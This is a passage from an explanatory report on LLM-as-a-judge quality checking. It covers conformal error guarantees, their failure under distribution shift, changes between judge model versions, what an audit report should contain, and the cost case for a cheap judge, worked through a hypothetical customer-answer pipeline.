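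*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this idea to judges that choose the better of two texts. A cheap judge gives a verdict if it is confident, and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident, the system gives no verdict. In a test on summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people, and the method was guaranteed to meet it for at least 90% of calibration sets. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, with verdicts on 56% of the pairs. GPT-4 with a threshold chosen without a safety margin met the target in 47.5% of trials.

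Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, used a similar method for judges that mark answers right or wrong. When a judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again before abstaining. Average error rates stayed at or below the target for every judge, including weak ones, but under a strict 5% target the judges gave almost no verdicts on two harder sets of questions. The proof assumes thresholds fixed in advance, while the main method searches many pairs of thresholds, so the paper also reports a more cautious version that corrects for the search.

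These guarantees limit the share of verdicts that are wrong, not *e*. The company's judge gave 516 wrong verdicts, or 5.2%, while *e* was 3.0%. *e* can also be much higher. If a judge rejects 9,000 answers, 100 of them wrongly, and accepts 1,000, of which 400 are wrong, then 5% of its verdicts are wrong and *e* is 40%.

Even when *e* is low, one group of outputs can be mostly wrong. In *DelistBench*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI systems search the web for records of companies leaving a stock exchange. They accepted a record automatically if its risk score was below a threshold meant to keep errors at 5%. With one system, 177 of 300 test records passed, and 12 of those (6.8%) were wrong. Chance could explain the excess over 5%, but all 12 errors were among the 17 accepted records about shares whose delisting had been announced by the cutoff date.

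*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) offers a guarantee closer to what the company wants. Its method trains a model to predict the quality of each output, then accepts a new output only if few of the bad outputs in a calibration set have predicted scores as high. The cutoff adjusts for the number of outputs under test. This keeps the expected share of bad outputs among those accepted below the target. The guarantee holds on average over many batches, so a particular batch can exceed the target.

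### When the guarantees lapse

All three guarantees require the calibration set and the new outputs to come from the same distribution, or at least to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) tested a related method that decides when a model should answer. When the researchers calibrated it on easier problems and used it on harder ones, two of the models had error rates several times the target. Recalibrating with 25 labelled problems of the new kind brought errors back under control, but the models then answered fewer questions.

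A guarantee that holds under every possible change requires some new labels. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved that labels from an old task and unlabelled outputs from a new one can't guarantee that a judge's confidence scores are accurate on the new task. Even a few new labels can help a lot. In their experiments, adjusting the scores with 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for one adjustment carried over from another task.

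A guarantee can still hold in practice after conditions change. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, many of the top results had changed, but error rates stayed below the targets.

These guarantees still hold when the checker has a blind spot, as long as the calibration labels reveal the errors in it, but the system has to accept fewer outputs. In *Pause and Reflect*, one model answered no questions under a 5% limit because its attempts agreed unanimously on too many wrong answers. The guarantees don't cover errors that the labels also miss.

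### What requires a new measurement

A new version of the judge can greatly change the rejection rate. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive models review the same submissions to a machine-learning conference. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, and by 53 between two Gemini models. In a smaller test, the two Opus versions still differed by 79 points when both were told that about 30% of papers are accepted.

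A newer version of a judge can be more lenient than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found this with Qwen, while an update to Mistral led it to give 93% of research proposals the same score. They suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on fixed examples before using it. If only its strictness has changed, the operator can adjust the threshold. If it ranks outputs differently, the operator has to score them again, and if it barely distinguishes them, the operator shouldn't use it.

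The company already has 800 labelled answers for such a test. Each accepted answer in the audit represents 15.3 answers, and each rejected one represents 4. If a new judge catches 10 of the 18 errors the old judge missed and 130 of the 140 it caught, the new judge's estimated sensitivity is (10 × 15.3 + 130 × 4)/836, or about 81%. The estimate is valid only while the generator and the customers' questions stay the same.

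| What changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt, threshold or batch size | *s* and *f* on the old labelled answers, then *e* with a new audit |
| The generator, including any further training | *p*, *s*, *f* and *e*, with new labels |
| The kinds of questions customers ask | *p*, *s*, *f* and *e*, with new labels for each important kind |
| A database that the judge consults | *s* and *f* on affected answers, then *e* |
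| Nothing that the company knows of | *e* with regular small audits, and the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of answers |

The last row matters because a vendor can update a model without notice. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends locking the judge's version and testing every update on the full validation set before release.

### What to report

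Overall agreement between a judge and its auditors isn't enough to calculate the judge's sensitivity, *s*. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), people checked 225 answers that a judge had accepted and 225 that it had rejected. They disagreed with 22 of the acceptances and 9 of the rejections, so overall agreement was 93%. The escaped error rate is 22/225, or 9.8%, but *s* also depends on the rejection rate. It would be about 91% if the judge rejected half of all answers, and about 46% if it rejected 8%.

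A report therefore needs the counts behind each rate. The company's report could look like this, assuming 120 of the 140 errors in the rejected sample were minor and 20 were serious.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rejection rate (*r*) | 8.0% (800 of 10,000) |
| Escaped error rate (*e*) | 3.0% (18 of 600), 95% interval 1.8% to 4.7% |
| Rejections that were justified | 70% (140 of 200) |
| *s* for minor errors | 68%, interval about 56% to 78% |
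| *s* for serious errors | 63%, interval about 34% to 85% |
| *s* for dangerous advice | Not measured; no cases in either audit |
| Whose errors | This generator's own, on real customer questions |
| Source of the labels | Experts who did not see the judge's verdicts |
| Dates and versions | Dates of the answers and audits; exact versions of generator, judge and prompt |

Readers can use the entry on whose errors the audit covered to check whether *s* applies to the pipeline or comes from a benchmark. The line on dangerous advice is there so that they don't take an absence of cases as evidence of safety. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, also ask for results that aren't averaged together and for a plan to maintain or retire the judge.

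### The case for a cheap judge with poor sensitivity

A judge that misses a third of all errors can still save money. The 480 minor and 80 serious errors that the company's judge caught would have cost about $8,960. Handling 800 rejections at $7 each costs $5,600, and running the judge at one cent per answer costs $100. The judge saves about $3,300 per 10,000 answers. With the same false rejection rate and mix of errors, it would break even at a sensitivity of about 24%.

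A more expensive model may add little accuracy. In Yao and colleagues' tests, two cheap systems with web access got 76% to 78% of records right, compared with 81.5% for the best system. The two cheap systems cost about 5% to 7% as much to run as the most expensive one. The tested systems produced records rather than judging them, and the costs exclude human review, but the same comparison applies to judges.

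The argument for using the judge is strongest when errors are fairly common, cost little each and are easy to correct, and when the judge rejects few correct answers. It fails when errors are rare. If only 1% of the company's answers were wrong, the same judge would catch 67 errors worth about $1,070, but running it and handling its rejections would cost about $2,400. The argument also fails for dangerous advice if the judge rarely catches it, however much money the judge saves on wrong refunds.

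The company also has to keep its other safeguards. Checking cuts the number of wrong answers that reach customers from 836 to 276 per 10,000. If having a judge leads the company to let the model answer three times as many questions, customers will receive about as many wrong answers as they would have without the judge at the original volume.
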